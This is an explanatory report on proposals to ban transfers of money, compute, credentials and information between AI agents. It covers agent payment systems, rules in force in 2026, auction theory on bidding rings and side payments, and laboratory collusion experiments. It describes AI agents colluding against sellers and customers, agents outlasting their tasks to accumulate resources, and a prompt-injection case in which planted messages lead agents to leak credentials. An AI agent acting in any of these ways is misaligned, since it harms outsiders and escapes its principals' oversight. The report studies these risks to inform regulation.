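# Banning resource transfers between AI agents to prevent collusion and accumulation

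## What would a ban on transfers between AI agents forbid?

A ban on transfers between AI agents would forbid AI systems that work for people and organisations from giving one another money, computing power, access rights or information. The aim would be to keep them from conspiring against outsiders or building up power. Older restrictions follow similar reasoning. Competition law limits what rival firms may pay or tell one another, and financial regulators limit who may move money and on what terms. The question is now practical because AI agents buy, sell, delegate and negotiate with each other, often without a person reviewing the individual deal.

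### Agents, principals and an ordinary purchase

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools, accounts or messages. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the model uses the result to plan the next one.

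Under existing US law, an agent's wallet can move money but cannot be held legally responsible when something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). Any rule on transfers therefore has to bind a principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, even if it is worded as a rule for agents.

Suppose a furniture retailer's purchasing agent needs current timber prices, and a market-data firm sells them through its own agent. The purchasing agent requests the figures. The data firm's server replies with a price, a payment address and 402, a status code from the early web that long went unused. The purchasing agent then signs a transfer in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. An intermediary confirms the payment on a public ledger, and the server releases the figures. International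 Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) describes these steps, which take seconds and require no account, subscription or card number. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created the method, called x402, and counted more than 160 million payments by agents on its Base network in June 2026. In July the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open technical standards, announced that 40 organisations, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services, had joined the body now in charge of x402.

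The timber deal contains two transfers, since money goes one way and information the other.

### Money, compute, credentials and information

A transfer is any act by which one agent gives another money, compute, credentials or information. Compute is processing time on computer chips, which agents need to run. A credential is a password, key or digital token that gives access to an account or system.

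| Resource | What the giver has afterwards | What a supervisor can count | How to undo the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Less, by the amount paid | Balances and payments | Refund, or reversal by the payment provider where its rules allow |
| Compute | Less capacity for its own work | Metered use at the cloud provider | Withdrawal of the unused part; spent hours are gone |
| Credentials | The same access as before | Log-ins, but not copies | Cancellation by the issuer, which ends future use only |
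| Information | Everything it had before | Messages, where someone can read them | No reliable way |

An agent that transfers money or compute no longer has what it gave away. If an agent with $100 pays $60 to another, it has $40 left, and the total is still $100 however often the two pass it back and forth. A supervisor who watches balances can therefore cap what any group of agents holds. Credentials and information are copied, so the giver keeps them. If an agent shares a password with ten others, eleven agents have it and each can share it again, so limiting the original transfer doesn't limit how many agents end up with access. Limits on the size of transfers also do little, because a bidder's highest acceptable price is only a few digits long and a key to a company's servers fits in a short message.

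Data transfers are also harder to reverse than payments. Reid and colleagues list "cross-boundary irreversibility" among the conditions that make failures more likely: once data has passed from one organisation to another, the sender cannot take it back alone and has to rely on the other side's goodwill, a contract dispute or a court. They say the same of binding commitments, so a payment is not always easy to undo. But a refund restores what the payer lost, while a recipient who "returns" a customer list may still have a copy. Credentials fall in between, because the issuer can cancel a key but cannot undo what the holder read or changed in the meantime by doing so.

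A language-model agent may also treat information it receives as an instruction. Riegler and Gautam, cited by Reid and colleagues, counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant such instructions on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. An attack can include a command with blanks for the agent to fill in with its own credentials, so an ordinary message can cause a transfer of access that no principal wanted.

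The severity of a ban would depend largely on what counts as "information". Price quotes, orders and delivery dates are all information, so a literal ban on transferring all four resources would prevent the retailer's agent from asking what the timber figures cost, and would end direct dealings between agents. A workable rule would have to specify which kinds of information it covers, or exempt information and restrict only money, compute and credentials.

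### Collusion, cooperation and accumulation

Writers on AI define collusion in slightly different ways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, defines it as "undesired cooperation", without specifying who must find it undesired. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines it as cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. Reid and colleagues define it as coordination that breaks the rules of the agents' shared environment. These definitions can give different results. If two sellers' agents divide up customers on a platform that doesn't forbid it, they harm consumers without breaking the platform's rules. A definition that covers both concerns is cooperation between agents that breaks the rules they are under or harms people outside the arrangement.

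Tacit collusion is collusion that agents sustain by observing and responding to each other's actions, without messages or an agreement. For example, each seller's agent finds that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price increases, and all the agents settle on prices above the competitive level. Language-model agents have done this in simulated markets. Nothing passes between the sellers except public prices.

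When agents do transfer something, the form of the transfer seldom reveals its purpose. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One assistant pays the other to give way, and the assistant that is paid can spend the money on something its user wants more. If the host charges a fixed price, both users gain and the host loses nothing.

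Now suppose the host auctions the room, starting at $100, and one user is willing to pay up to $300 and the other up to $200. Open bidding would bring the host about $200. If the first user's assistant instead pays the other assistant $50 not to bid, it gets the room for $100 and spends $150 in all. Each user is $50 better off, and the host is $100 worse off. The assistants have formed a bidding ring, a group of bidders who agree not to compete in an auction. The $50 is a side payment, a transfer made outside the official rules of the market to reward another party for going along with a joint plan. In a ledger, it would look exactly like the harmless payment in the fixed-price case.

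Accumulation is the growth of one agent's or one group's share of money, compute, access or influence, and it can happen without collusion. Reid and colleagues warn of agents that outlast the task they were deployed for and keep gathering resources, reputation and information, and of groups of agents that come to dominate the registries and marketplaces others depend on. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about the people behind the agents. Early studies find that more capable agents negotiate better deals, so wealthy users can buy better agents and use their gains to buy even better ones. A rule that helped stop agents from escaping their principals' control might do nothing to stop some principals from gaining an advantage over the rest, or vice versa.

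There are two main arguments for restricting transfers between AI agents. The first is that transfers sustain collusion, because a bidder that stands aside or a seller that gives up customers wants something in return. This argument fails if agents collude about as well without paying each other. The second is that transfers let power concentrate, because one agent can gather resources held by many. This argument is weaker if agents grow mainly by selling to people and ordinary businesses, which the ban would still allow.

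### Whose agents a rule would cover

The effect of a ban depends heavily on how the agents' principals are related. Agents with the same principal routinely pass resources to each other. A coding assistant may start several worker agents, give each one part of the job and the files and permissions it needs, and collect the results. Banning these transfers would be like a company forbidding its departments to share a budget or files.

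Agents working for different, non-competing principals deal with each other as buyer and supplier, like the retailer and the data firm. Trade between such agents is still new. Reid and colleagues point to Walmart, where software agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers within set limits, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

The most obvious target of a ban is transfers between agents of competing principals, since a payment from one bidder to another, or a message about next week's prices, can directly harm customers. But even competitors have honest reasons to exchange some things. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks got better at detecting fraud by sharing patterns while keeping customer data to themselves.

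Reid and colleagues instead sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may work under an agreed framework such as a marketplace's terms, or agents may meet on the open internet with no authority over them. This scheme helps determine who could enforce a rule, but it does not settle whether the rule is needed, because rivals and trading partners are both found in shared marketplaces and on the open internet.

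The relations can also change. A wholesaler that supplies a shop and also sells to the public online is the shop's partner in some transactions and its competitor in others. Some agents are also untethered, meaning that nobody can in practice trace their actions to a legally accountable person or organisation. Nobody can tell whether such an agent is a competitor, so a rule limited to competitors cannot work without some means of identification.

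### Weaker rules than a ban

A ban is the strictest of several possible rules. A cap limits the size of each transfer, a rate limit restricts the total amount transferred per period, and a transaction tax adds a charge to each transfer. A human approval rule allows transfers of any size, but only after a person consents.

Their effects differ a good deal even in a simple case. Suppose the retailer's agent buys 10,000 price figures a day at one cent each, for $100 in total, and a bidding ring elsewhere wants to make a single $50 side payment.

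- A ban stops both.
- A cap of $1 per transfer leaves the data purchases alone and blocks the side payment, unless the ring resorts to splitting, which means spreading a transfer over many identities or many small payments to stay under a limit. Fifty payments of $1 would do.
- A rate limit of $50 a day cuts the data purchases in half and lets the side payment through.
- A tax of a tenth of a cent per transfer costs the retailer $10 a day and the ring almost nothing. A tax of 10 per cent of the value would cost the retailer the same $10 and the ring $5.
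- Human approval at ten seconds a payment would take nearly 28 hours for each day's data purchases.

Given the last figure, approval suits large and rare transfers. Reid and colleagues recommend it for irreversible or high-value transactions and warn of "consent fatigue", in which people who are asked repeatedly come to approve everything.

All these limits work only for things that can be measured. Money can be counted in dollars and computing power in chip-hours, but credentials and information have no natural unit, so rules for them have to be based on the kind of content or the kind of recipient instead.

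### The sandbox economy

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, offer the closest thing to a general framework for such choices. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and they describe any such economy by its origin and its permeability. Its origin may be deliberate or accidental, and its permeability is the degree to which it and the human economy outside can affect each other.

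At the sealed end of the scale, a fraud or market crash among agents hurts nobody outside, which makes a sealed economy useful for experiments. If a fully permeable economy arises by accident, agents take part in the human economy. The authors expect a vast, permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately build something else. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. But they say a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and businesses to be worth anything.

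Most of their proposals therefore lie between the extremes. Agents might use their own currency, with some human oversight when it is exchanged for ordinary money. Riskier sectors might test agents in a sealed environment before release. Permeability also results from many separate choices, so no single company or regulator can set it.

The framework fits a transfer ban only in part. Permeability concerns exchange between the agents' economy and everyone else's, whereas a transfer ban stops exchange among the agents themselves. Agents in a sealed sandbox could still pay each other freely, and an agent under a transfer ban could still sell to people. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade, and propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of currency. They come closest to a prohibition when they suggest that the law might make transactions with unverified and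 unregistered agents illegal.

### Rules in force in 2026

Press and industry accounts from June to October 2026 describe no general ban on transfers between AI agents. These accounts mainly cover the United States and China, and could omit any ban in European, British or US state law, in a platform's terms or in an AI laboratory's policies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes a general instruction that the company's models carefully control real-world side effects when they act as agents.

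As of late August, the US federal government had issued no rules on agents' payments, according to International Business Times. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) relayed a report in June that the senator was preparing legislation, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes a September session on who had sent an agent and who would take responsibility for its payments. Delaware has moved towards enabling such commerce with a proposal for a new type of corporate entity for autonomous agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026).

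China has gone further with rules that rely on identification and limits. Its first national standard for connecting agents gives them digital identity cards (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). In August the Payment and Clearing Association of China, an industry body under the central bank's supervision, issued a convention for its members. Its requirements include "know-your-agent" checks, clear agreements on liability, a filing with the association before launch, and measures such as transaction limits (Yicai Global, *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments*).

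American banks have imposed the strictest measures. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup does not let outside agents log into customers' accounts or make transactions there, and that JPMorgan Chase is blocking them until its own protective tools are ready. Bank of America limits their access while it works out who is liable for a payment that an agent authorises, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Citi still lets customers give certain providers read-only access to account information. The banks cite liability, security and the prospect that agents will move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest, but not collusion between agents. Paying 3 per cent interest to keep those deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The restrictions cover access to customers'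 bank accounts, whoever the payee is, so an agent that already holds stablecoins in a wallet elsewhere can still pay other agents.

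## Does collusion need side payments?

In the standard economic models, rivals can collude without paying each other, but they usually earn less than they would with payments. How much less depends mainly on whether they will meet again. The models were developed to study firms and human bidders. They assume that each party pursues its own profit and can work out its best plan, so they apply to a capable bidding agent about as well as to a construction company.

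### One auction with two bidders

Suppose two agents want the same item and the seller holds a second-price auction. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. The seller sets no reserve price, which is a minimum below which it would refuse to sell. Each agent knows what the item is worth to its own principal but not to the other's. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100.

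If the agents compete, each does best by bidding its value. A lower bid risks losing an item that would have cost less than it was worth, and a higher bid risks winning at a loss. The agent with the higher value therefore wins and pays the lower value. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 divide the range into three parts of equal average length, so the lower value averages 33.3 and the higher one 66.7. On average, the seller receives 33.3 and the winner gains the difference between the two values, which is also 33.3.

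Suppose the agents form a ring but cannot pay each other. They want the item to go to whichever values it more, but they can't find out by asking, because either could claim a value of 100 without penalty. They toss a coin instead. The winner bids 100, the other bids 0, and the item sells for nothing. A bidder picked at random values the item at 50 on average, so the pair earns 50 on average.

With side payments, the ring can hold a knockout, which is a private auction among its members before the real one. Each agent makes a private bid. The higher bidder pays its bid to the other agent and wins the item for nothing in the real auction. A higher private bid wins the knockout more often but makes each win more expensive, and in this example the two effects balance when each agent bids a third of its value. The agent with the higher value therefore always wins, and the pair earns 66.7 on average.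 If the values are 90 and 60, the private bids are 30 and 20. The stronger agent pays its partner 30 and keeps 60, whereas competing would have left it with 30 and its partner with nothing.

| | Bidders together | Seller | Total | Ring's gain over competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | |
| Ring without payments | 50 | 0 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Ring with payments | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

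A ban on payments thus halves the gain from colluding, from 33.3 to 16.7. The proportion is the same with more bidders. Ten bidders with values spread in the same way earn a total of 9.1 when they compete, 50 in a ring that picks its winner at random, and 90.9 in a ring with payments. Colluding therefore gains them 40.9 without payments and 81.8 with them.

### What the ban does to the seller

The seller gets nothing in either ring, so a ban on payments can help the seller only if it stops the ring from forming. That depends on the other costs of colluding. If effort and expected fines total 20 per auction, the ring with payments still makes a profit of 13.3, but the ring without them would lose 3.3, so the ban prevents collusion. If those costs total only 10, both rings are profitable, so the agents collude despite the ban and the seller is no better off.

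In that second case the ban also adds waste. Half the time the coin flip gives the item to the agent that values it less, by 33.3 on average, so the average loss over all auctions is 16.7. The ring's members bear this loss, which is why the ban discourages them, but nobody else gains what they lose.

In this example, strong bidders have no reason to refuse to join a ring that decides by coin toss. An agent with value v that competes wins with probability v/100 and pays v/2 on average when it wins, so its expected profit is v²/200. In the coin-toss ring, its expected profit is v/2. The difference is v(100 − v)/200, which is zero at values of 0 and 100 and positive in between. An agent with value 50 expects 25 instead of 12.5, and an agent with value 90 expects 45 instead of 40.5. Strong bidders gain more from the knockout than from the coin toss, since the knockout adds 16.7 to every agent's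 expected profit, whatever its value.

The coin-toss ring also doesn't need anyone to enforce it. The chosen agent bids 100, so a partner that broke the agreement would have to pay 100 for an item worth no more than that. A spiteful partner could still raise the chosen agent's price, because the chosen agent pays whatever its partner bids. The ring is more fragile in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. The chosen agent has to bid low to get a low price, so its partner can take the item by bidding slightly more. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, similarly found that rings that can't control their members' bids can end all competition among members in second-price auctions, but not in first-price ones.

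A reserve price protects the seller much better than the ban does. With a reserve of r, either ring buys at r whenever at least one member's value is above r. In the ring without payments, every such member bids r and the seller draws lots. The seller's average revenue is r × (1 − (r/100)²), which peaks at 38.5 when r is 57.7. That is more than the 33.3 the seller would get from honest competitors with no reserve. If the agents are in fact competing, the same reserve brings in 41.0. However, the item goes unsold a third of the time at this reserve, and the seller needs to know roughly how buyers' values are distributed.

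Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior*, concluded that a seller facing a bidding ring should raise the reserve price as the ring gets bigger. Zhang (2022), in *Collusion enforcement in repeated first-price auctions*, finds reserve prices very effective against rings that bid together repeatedly, although the best reserve price depends on the members' patience and doesn't always rise with it.

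### How general the result is

*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) proved that in first-price auctions, a "weak cartel", meaning a ring whose members cannot make side payments, "can do no better than have its members submit identical bids". Every member whose value is above the reserve price bids the reserve price, and the seller picks one of them at random, as in the coin toss. A "strong cartel", which can make payments and keep newcomers out, in effect auctions the item again among its members, so it goes to the one who values it most.

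The survey *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) sets out the theorem's conditions. The ring has to include every bidder. Each bidder's value has to be private and independent of the others', and all values have to come from the same distribution, which may be any of a large class. The ring also controls its members' bids, so they cannot cheat at the auction itself.

Whether a ring can work without payments depends on how bidders' values are spread. Condorelli's *Weak Cartels at Standard Auctions* shows that such a ring can leave every bidder at least as well off as competition does, unless higher values are always less likely than lower ones. When higher values are less likely, a strong bidder expects weak opposition and prefers to compete. Suppose the likelihood of a value falls in a straight line from 0 to 100, where it reaches zero. An agent with value 100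 then expects to earn 66.7 by competing and 50 from the coin toss, and any agent with a value above about 63 would refuse to join. Evenly spread values are exactly on the boundary, which is why the strongest bidder in the original example gains nothing from the ring. Che, Condorelli and Kim's *Weak Cartels and Collusion-Proof Auctions* (2018) reaches a similar condition for a wider set of auctions. A ban on payments would therefore break up a ring completely in some markets where most bidders care little about the item and a few care a lot.

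At the other extreme, the item may be worth the same to every bidder, like a parcel of foreign currency. As Hendricks and colleagues point out, a ring that includes every bidder can then choose its winner at random without losing anything, so a ban on payments would not reduce its gain.

### Rivals who meet again

Many agents will face the same rivals every day, which can let them collude without any transfer. In the simplest case, two sellers have equal costs and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. Suppose a high price earns each seller $50 a day. Either could undercut the other by a cent and earn nearly $100 today, but the other would retaliate tomorrow, the price would drop to cost, and both would earn nothing from then on.

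Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on how much a seller values future profit. The discount factor δ is what a dollar of the next day's profit is worth today. It is below 1 because money later is worth less than money now, and because the sellers may never meet again. Keeping the high price is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 100. The high price can last if 50/(1 − δ) is at least 100, so δ must be at least 1/2.

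With n equal sellers, one that undercuts the rest gives up a daily share of 100/n to gain 100 once. The same steps give a minimum δ of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five sellers and 0.9 for ten. Daily sales make this minimum easy to meet, because at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, δ from one day to the next is about 0.9999. By this formula, thousands of sellers could hold the price up.

In practice, slow detection and infrequent contact make collusion harder to sustain. If rivals take 30 days to notice a secret discount, the condition applies to δ³⁰ instead of δ. If two sellers have only a 40 per cent chance of facing each other again, δ cannot be above 0.4 and they cannot sustain the high price. The condition also doesn't explain how sellers would arrive at a high price without discussing it. Selling at cost every day is equally stable, so the condition shows that tacit collusion can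 survive, but not that it will arise.

The same reasoning applies to auctions. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), a study of bidding algorithms, describes two ways for bidders to collude without side payments. In one, both bidders submit the smallest allowed bid in every auction and each wins half the time. If either bids higher, they return to competing permanently, so they must be able to see each other's bids. In the other, the winner of one auction lets its opponent win the next. Taking turns earns the two agents in the original example 50 per auction, the same as the coin toss, because turns don't depend on who values the item more.

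### Favours in place of money

To recover the other 16.7 without paying each other, rivals in repeated dealings need the agent with the lower value to stand aside voluntarily. That agent needs a reward for doing so, which can be a better chance of winning later.

*Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) shows how two firms whose costs change from one period to the next can collude without side payments. For example, two sellers compete for one contract a day, for which the customer will pay up to $10. Each seller's cost is equally likely to be $2 or $6, and only that seller knows which. The sellers tell each other their costs, and the one with the lower cost takes the contract at $10. If their costs are equal, they toss a coin.

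A seller whose cost is $6 is tempted to say its cost is $2, because it might then win the contract and make $4. The arrangement therefore compensates a seller that stood aside by giving it the contract, without a coin toss, the next time both costs are equal. That raises its expected profit by $4 if both costs are then $2, or by $2 if both are $6. Because the costs are equal, the other seller's expected profit falls by the same amount. One seller has in effect paid the other about $3 without a transfer that a ledger would record.

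With these numbers, the favour must be worth between $2 and $4 at the time of the report. If it is worth less, sellers with high costs will pretend to have low ones, and if it is worth more, sellers with low costs will pretend to have high ones to collect favours. An average of $3 falls within this range, and still does if sellers somewhat discount future favours. A complete arrangement must also keep both sellers honest while a favour is outstanding. Athey and Bagwell proved that two sufficiently patient firms can do this and earn as much as a ring whose members can pay each other.

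This depends on ties, which let the firms return a favour without losing anything. If values can be any number in a range, exact ties practically never happen. Aoyagi (2003) studied that case in *Bid rotation and collusion in repeated auctions*. Bidders reported their values to a coordinator, who sometimes put recent winners at a disadvantage for a while. They did better than by taking turns, but not as well as with payments. Aoyagi (2007) found conditions under which bidders can collect nearly the full amount when the number of possible values is limited.

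All of these arrangements use messages. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004), in *Tacit collusion in repeated auctions*, studied bidders who cannot talk or pay each other, in auctions where the seller announces only who won. Such bidders can still do better than simple turn-taking if recent winners accept a lower chance of winning or sit out for a time. Their profits stay well below those of a ring with payments, though the gap shrinks in larger groups. Treating recent winners differently is essential. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2004), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, studied firms that share every punishment equally and found that the most profitable arrangement of this kind was a fixed price that ignores costs.

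*Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions* (Rachmilevitch, 2013) describes an especially simple way for two bidders to collude. They take turns having first choice. If the item is worth little to the bidder whose turn it is, that bidder can pass, let the other win, and keep first choice for the next auction.

The two agents with values from 0 to 100 can use this method without communicating. The agent whose turn it is bids 100 if it wants the item and 0 if it doesn't, and the other always bids a token amount. An agent should pass when its value for the item is less than the advantage of keeping the turn for the next auction. For very patient agents, the break-even value is about 23, and together they earn 58.9 per auction. That is 25.6 more than they would earn by competing, while a ring with payments gains 33.3. A ban on payments therefore removes less than a quarter of the gain from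 colluding when the same two agents meet often enough, rather than the half it first appeared to remove.

In repeated dealings, a ban on sharing information may therefore do more to prevent collusion than a ban on payments. Patient rivals may not need payments if they can talk, but if they can't, they lose some of their profit even in the best arrangements. Hendricks and colleagues similarly advise sellers to keep bids secret, so that the ring has to communicate and becomes easier to detect.

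### Where payments make a difference

Payments matter most when bidders meet only once and know more about their own values than about each other's. They can't return a favour in a later auction, and without payments they have little reason to reveal what the item is worth to them. Hendricks and colleagues conclude that bidders with private values can collude efficiently in a single auction if they can talk beforehand and pay each other. In their account, talking is necessary to find the bidder with the highest value, and payments are necessary to keep bidders honest about their values.

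A ban can prevent collusion even if the bidders know each other's values. In the holiday-room auction, the user willing to pay $300 gains $100 if the two assistants compete. A coin toss for the room at the $100 starting price would also be worth $100 to that user on average. If the user were willing to pay $310, competing would bring $110 and the coin toss $105, so the assistant would refuse the toss. But if that user paid the other $50 not to bid, both would be better off than if they competed. Banning the payment would therefore protect the host from collusion in this case.

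But someone has to enforce a one-off payment, because the winner has no selfish reason to pay once the auction is over. People in the laboratory auctions in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* (Agranov and Yariv, 2017) often paid anyway. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (Marshall and Marx) describes a US government timber sale in 1985 in which three companies agreed that one of them would win and share the logs with the other two. The winner never handed over the logs, and the head of one of the cheated companies became the prosecution's main witness.

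Some rings do solve this problem. Marshall and Marx also describe rings with changing membership that settled all payments at the end of each auction and did not need repeated dealings to capture the full gain. In Zhang's model, however, nobody can compel a member to pay, and promises are credible only because members expect to collude again. If members care too little about the future, they can sustain neither payments nor low bids, and the ring gains nothing. If they care enough, they get the full gain, and in between they can sustain only smaller payments. When nothing else enforces payment, side payments and favours both depend on members' patience, so there are fewer cases where a ban on payments would determine whether a ring can collude.

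Some differences between the parties increase the need for side payments, but others do not. Suppose two sellers have equal costs, but one has a discount factor of 0.4 and the other 0.7. By the earlier reasoning, a seller goes along with a high price if its share of the customers is at least 1 − δ, where δ is its discount factor. The impatient seller needs 60 per cent and the patient one 30 per cent, so an unequal split satisfies both without side payments. This is the two-seller case of the result in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* that collusion is possible if and only if the average discount factor exceeds a threshold.

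Collusion without side payments is harder to sustain when sellers have unequal costs. Suppose customers still pay up to $10, but one seller's cost is always $2 and the other's is always $6. If collusion breaks down, the lower-cost seller charges just under $6 and earns about $4 per customer from then on, while the other earns nothing. Because the lower-cost seller would still earn this profit, and could gain a lot by taking the whole market for a day, it needs a share of at least 1 − δ/2 to keep to the high price. The other seller needs at least 1 − δ. Both can get the share they need only if δ is at least 2/3.

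With payments, the cheaper seller would serve every customer at $10 and pay the other to stay out. The fee must be at least 4(1 − δ) per customer to keep the other seller from undercutting, and no more than 4δ or the cheaper seller will stop paying. A suitable fee exists whenever δ is at least 1/2. A ban on payments would therefore prevent collusion for any δ between 1/2 and 2/3. Above 2/3, it would only make the sellers less efficient, since some customers would buy from the seller whose cost is $6. *Optimal collusion under cost asymmetry* also finds that the firm with the lowest costs has a disproportionately large gain from cheating when firms have no side payments and choose among the outcomes that are efficient for them.

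In the arrangement with a fee, one seller stays out of the market for good, so it can't be rewarded with a future share of that market. The same problem arises whenever one party bears the cost of a plan and another gets much of the benefit. Suppose two established sellers would each gain $600 if a newcomer gave up, but only one of them operates in the newcomer's area, and driving it out would cost that seller $800 in lost profit. It won't do so for its own $600 gain, but if the other seller contributes $300, both come out ahead. Without the payment, the newcomer survives unless the two sellers also deal with each other elsewhere and can settle the debt there.

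## How much more do people collude when they can pay one another?

In Agranov and Yariv's laboratory auctions between strangers, pairs who could talk and pay each other got the item for almost nothing in more than 70 per cent of cases, compared with less than a quarter for pairs who could only talk. The auctions were nearly the same as the two-bidder example above, in which a ban on payments would in theory halve the gain from colluding. In the experiment, the lack of payments cut the gain by about half in one type of auction and two-thirds in the other.

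### An auction with and without payments

Agranov and Yariv recruited 388 people at the University of California, Irvine. As in the earlier example, two bidders competed for one item, and each knew only their own value for it, which ranged from 0 to 100 points at one cent per point. Some sessions used first-price auctions and others second-price auctions. Sessions usually lasted ten rounds, with bidders randomly re-paired in each. The main results come from rounds 6 to 10, when people had got used to the game.

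Some bidders had no contact with each other. Others could chat freely by instant message after seeing their values and before bidding. The rest could chat and, after seeing the auction's result, send each other money. Any promises they made to pay were not binding.

| | Seller's revenue, first-price | Seller's revenue, second-price | Sold for 2 points or less, first-price | Sold for 2 points or less, second-price |
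|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 50.2 | 48.3 | 0% | 2% |
| Messages | 36.5 | 28.3 | 14% | 23% |
| Messages and payments | 8.7 | 8.0 | 71% | 79% |

Revenue without messages was well above the 33.3 that theory predicts, because people tend to bid too much in such experiments. Allowing messages alone lowered it by 27 per cent in first-price auctions and 41 per cent in second-price auctions. Agranov and Yariv call this effect limited, though a loss of that size would matter to a seller. When bidders could also pay one another, revenue fell to about a sixth of its original level.

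The bidder with the higher value won about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in all three conditions, so most of what the seller lost went to the bidders. On that basis, bidders with messages and payments gained about 41 points per auction from colluding. Bidders with only messages gained about 14 in first-price auctions and 20 in second-price ones. Most pairs without payments failed to collude, unlike the theoretical ring that tosses a coin.

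### Why the loser cooperates

A low price helps only the bidder who wins. Without payments, a bidder who lets another win gets nothing in return, so bidders have little to negotiate about. When bidders could chat but not pay one another, Agranov and Yariv found that they discussed values, bids or strategy in 46 per cent of first-price auctions and 36 per cent of second-price ones. In these conversations, bidders often understated their values or planned bids. In first-price auctions, the bidder with the higher value won 93 per cent of the time when nobody sent a message, but only 75 per cent after such a conversation.

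Payments gave both bidders a reason to want a low price. They now discussed their values in 87 per cent of auctions, and about two-thirds of the values they stated were true to within two points. Of those who announced a bid, 92 per cent kept to it in first-price auctions and 83 per cent in second-price ones. About 85 per cent of pairs discussed the same plan, and 68 per cent carried it out. Under this plan, both bidders state their values, and the one with the higher value wins for almost nothing and shares the profit with the other.

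Among winners who got the item for 2 points or less, 85 per cent in first-price auctions and 77 per cent in second-price auctions then sent the loser more than 2 points. At higher prices, only 17 and 6 per cent did. Winners who sent more than 2 points gave away 44 per cent of their profit on average, and most often exactly half. When a pair had agreed on a payment and the price was near zero, the loser received about 22 to 27 points on average. A bidder with a value of 33, the average for the lower of two values, can expect to earn only about 5 points by competing.

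An equal split also gives bidders a reason to report their values truthfully. Suppose the two values are 60 and 50. If both bidders tell the truth, the first wins and each ends up with 30. If the second exaggerates and wins, they share only 50, so the second bidder gets 25. But if winners usually kept 70 per cent, the second bidder would get 18 by telling the truth and 35 by lying. Agranov and Yariv point out that honest reporting is no longer stable once winners keep more than half.

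### Payments that theory does not predict

In theory, the option to pay should have made no difference. A self-interested winner has no reason to pay after the auction, so the other bidder should have ignored any promise of payment.

Collusion became more common with practice, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. Between the first five rounds and the next five, the share of items sold for almost nothing rose from 52 to 71 per cent in first-price auctions and from 59 to 79 per cent in second-price ones. Even in the last round, most winners who paid a near-zero price shared their profit.

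Agranov and Yariv also ran a few sessions in which nobody met the same partner twice. Payments again made collusion more common in both types of auction, and first-price revenue fell from 31.1 to 0.9. Second-price revenue fell from 41.0 to 28.0, but that drop was not statistically significant. Only 12 people took part in each of the two sessions with payments, so these figures are rough.

Repeated dealings produced no more collusion than payments did. In further sessions, the same two bidders played together repeatedly and could not pay each other. After each round, there was a 10 per cent chance that the game would end. When these pairs could exchange messages, the seller received 32.5 points in first-price auctions, far more than the 8.7 from strangers who could pay. In second-price auctions the seller received 14.2, and the spread of prices was statistically indistinguishable from that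 among paying strangers. Many pairs took turns, so the bidder with the higher value won only 63 per cent of these second-price auctions. Only 28 pairs took part in the repeated auctions with messages, but the second-price result fits the theory that rivals who meet often and can talk need payments less.

None of the conditions allowed payments without messages, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a rule blocked communication between bidders but allowed payments. Bidders also tended to discuss bids and payments in the same conversations, which makes it hard to tell how much each topic contributed to the low prices.

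### Bribes without conversation

The closest evidence on payments without messages comes from an experiment in which bidders could offer each other money but not chat. In *Auction Mechanisms and Bidder Collusion* (Llorente-Saguer and Zultan, 2014), 192 people in Bonn played 50 rounds each. In half the sessions, one bidder could make the other a final offer of money to stay out of the auction. If the other bidder accepted, the payment was binding and the first bidder paid nothing more for the item. Otherwise, both bid.

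The option to bribe cut the seller's average revenue from 38.9 to 19.0 in first-price auctions and from 33.9 to 19.0 in second-price ones. The loss was much smaller than Agranov and Yariv found, even though these payments were enforceable. Only about 42 per cent of rounds ended in an accepted bribe. Bidders with values above 80 turned down about four-fifths of the offers that would have earned them more than the auction. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan suggest that these bidders overestimated their chances of winning or found the offers unfair.

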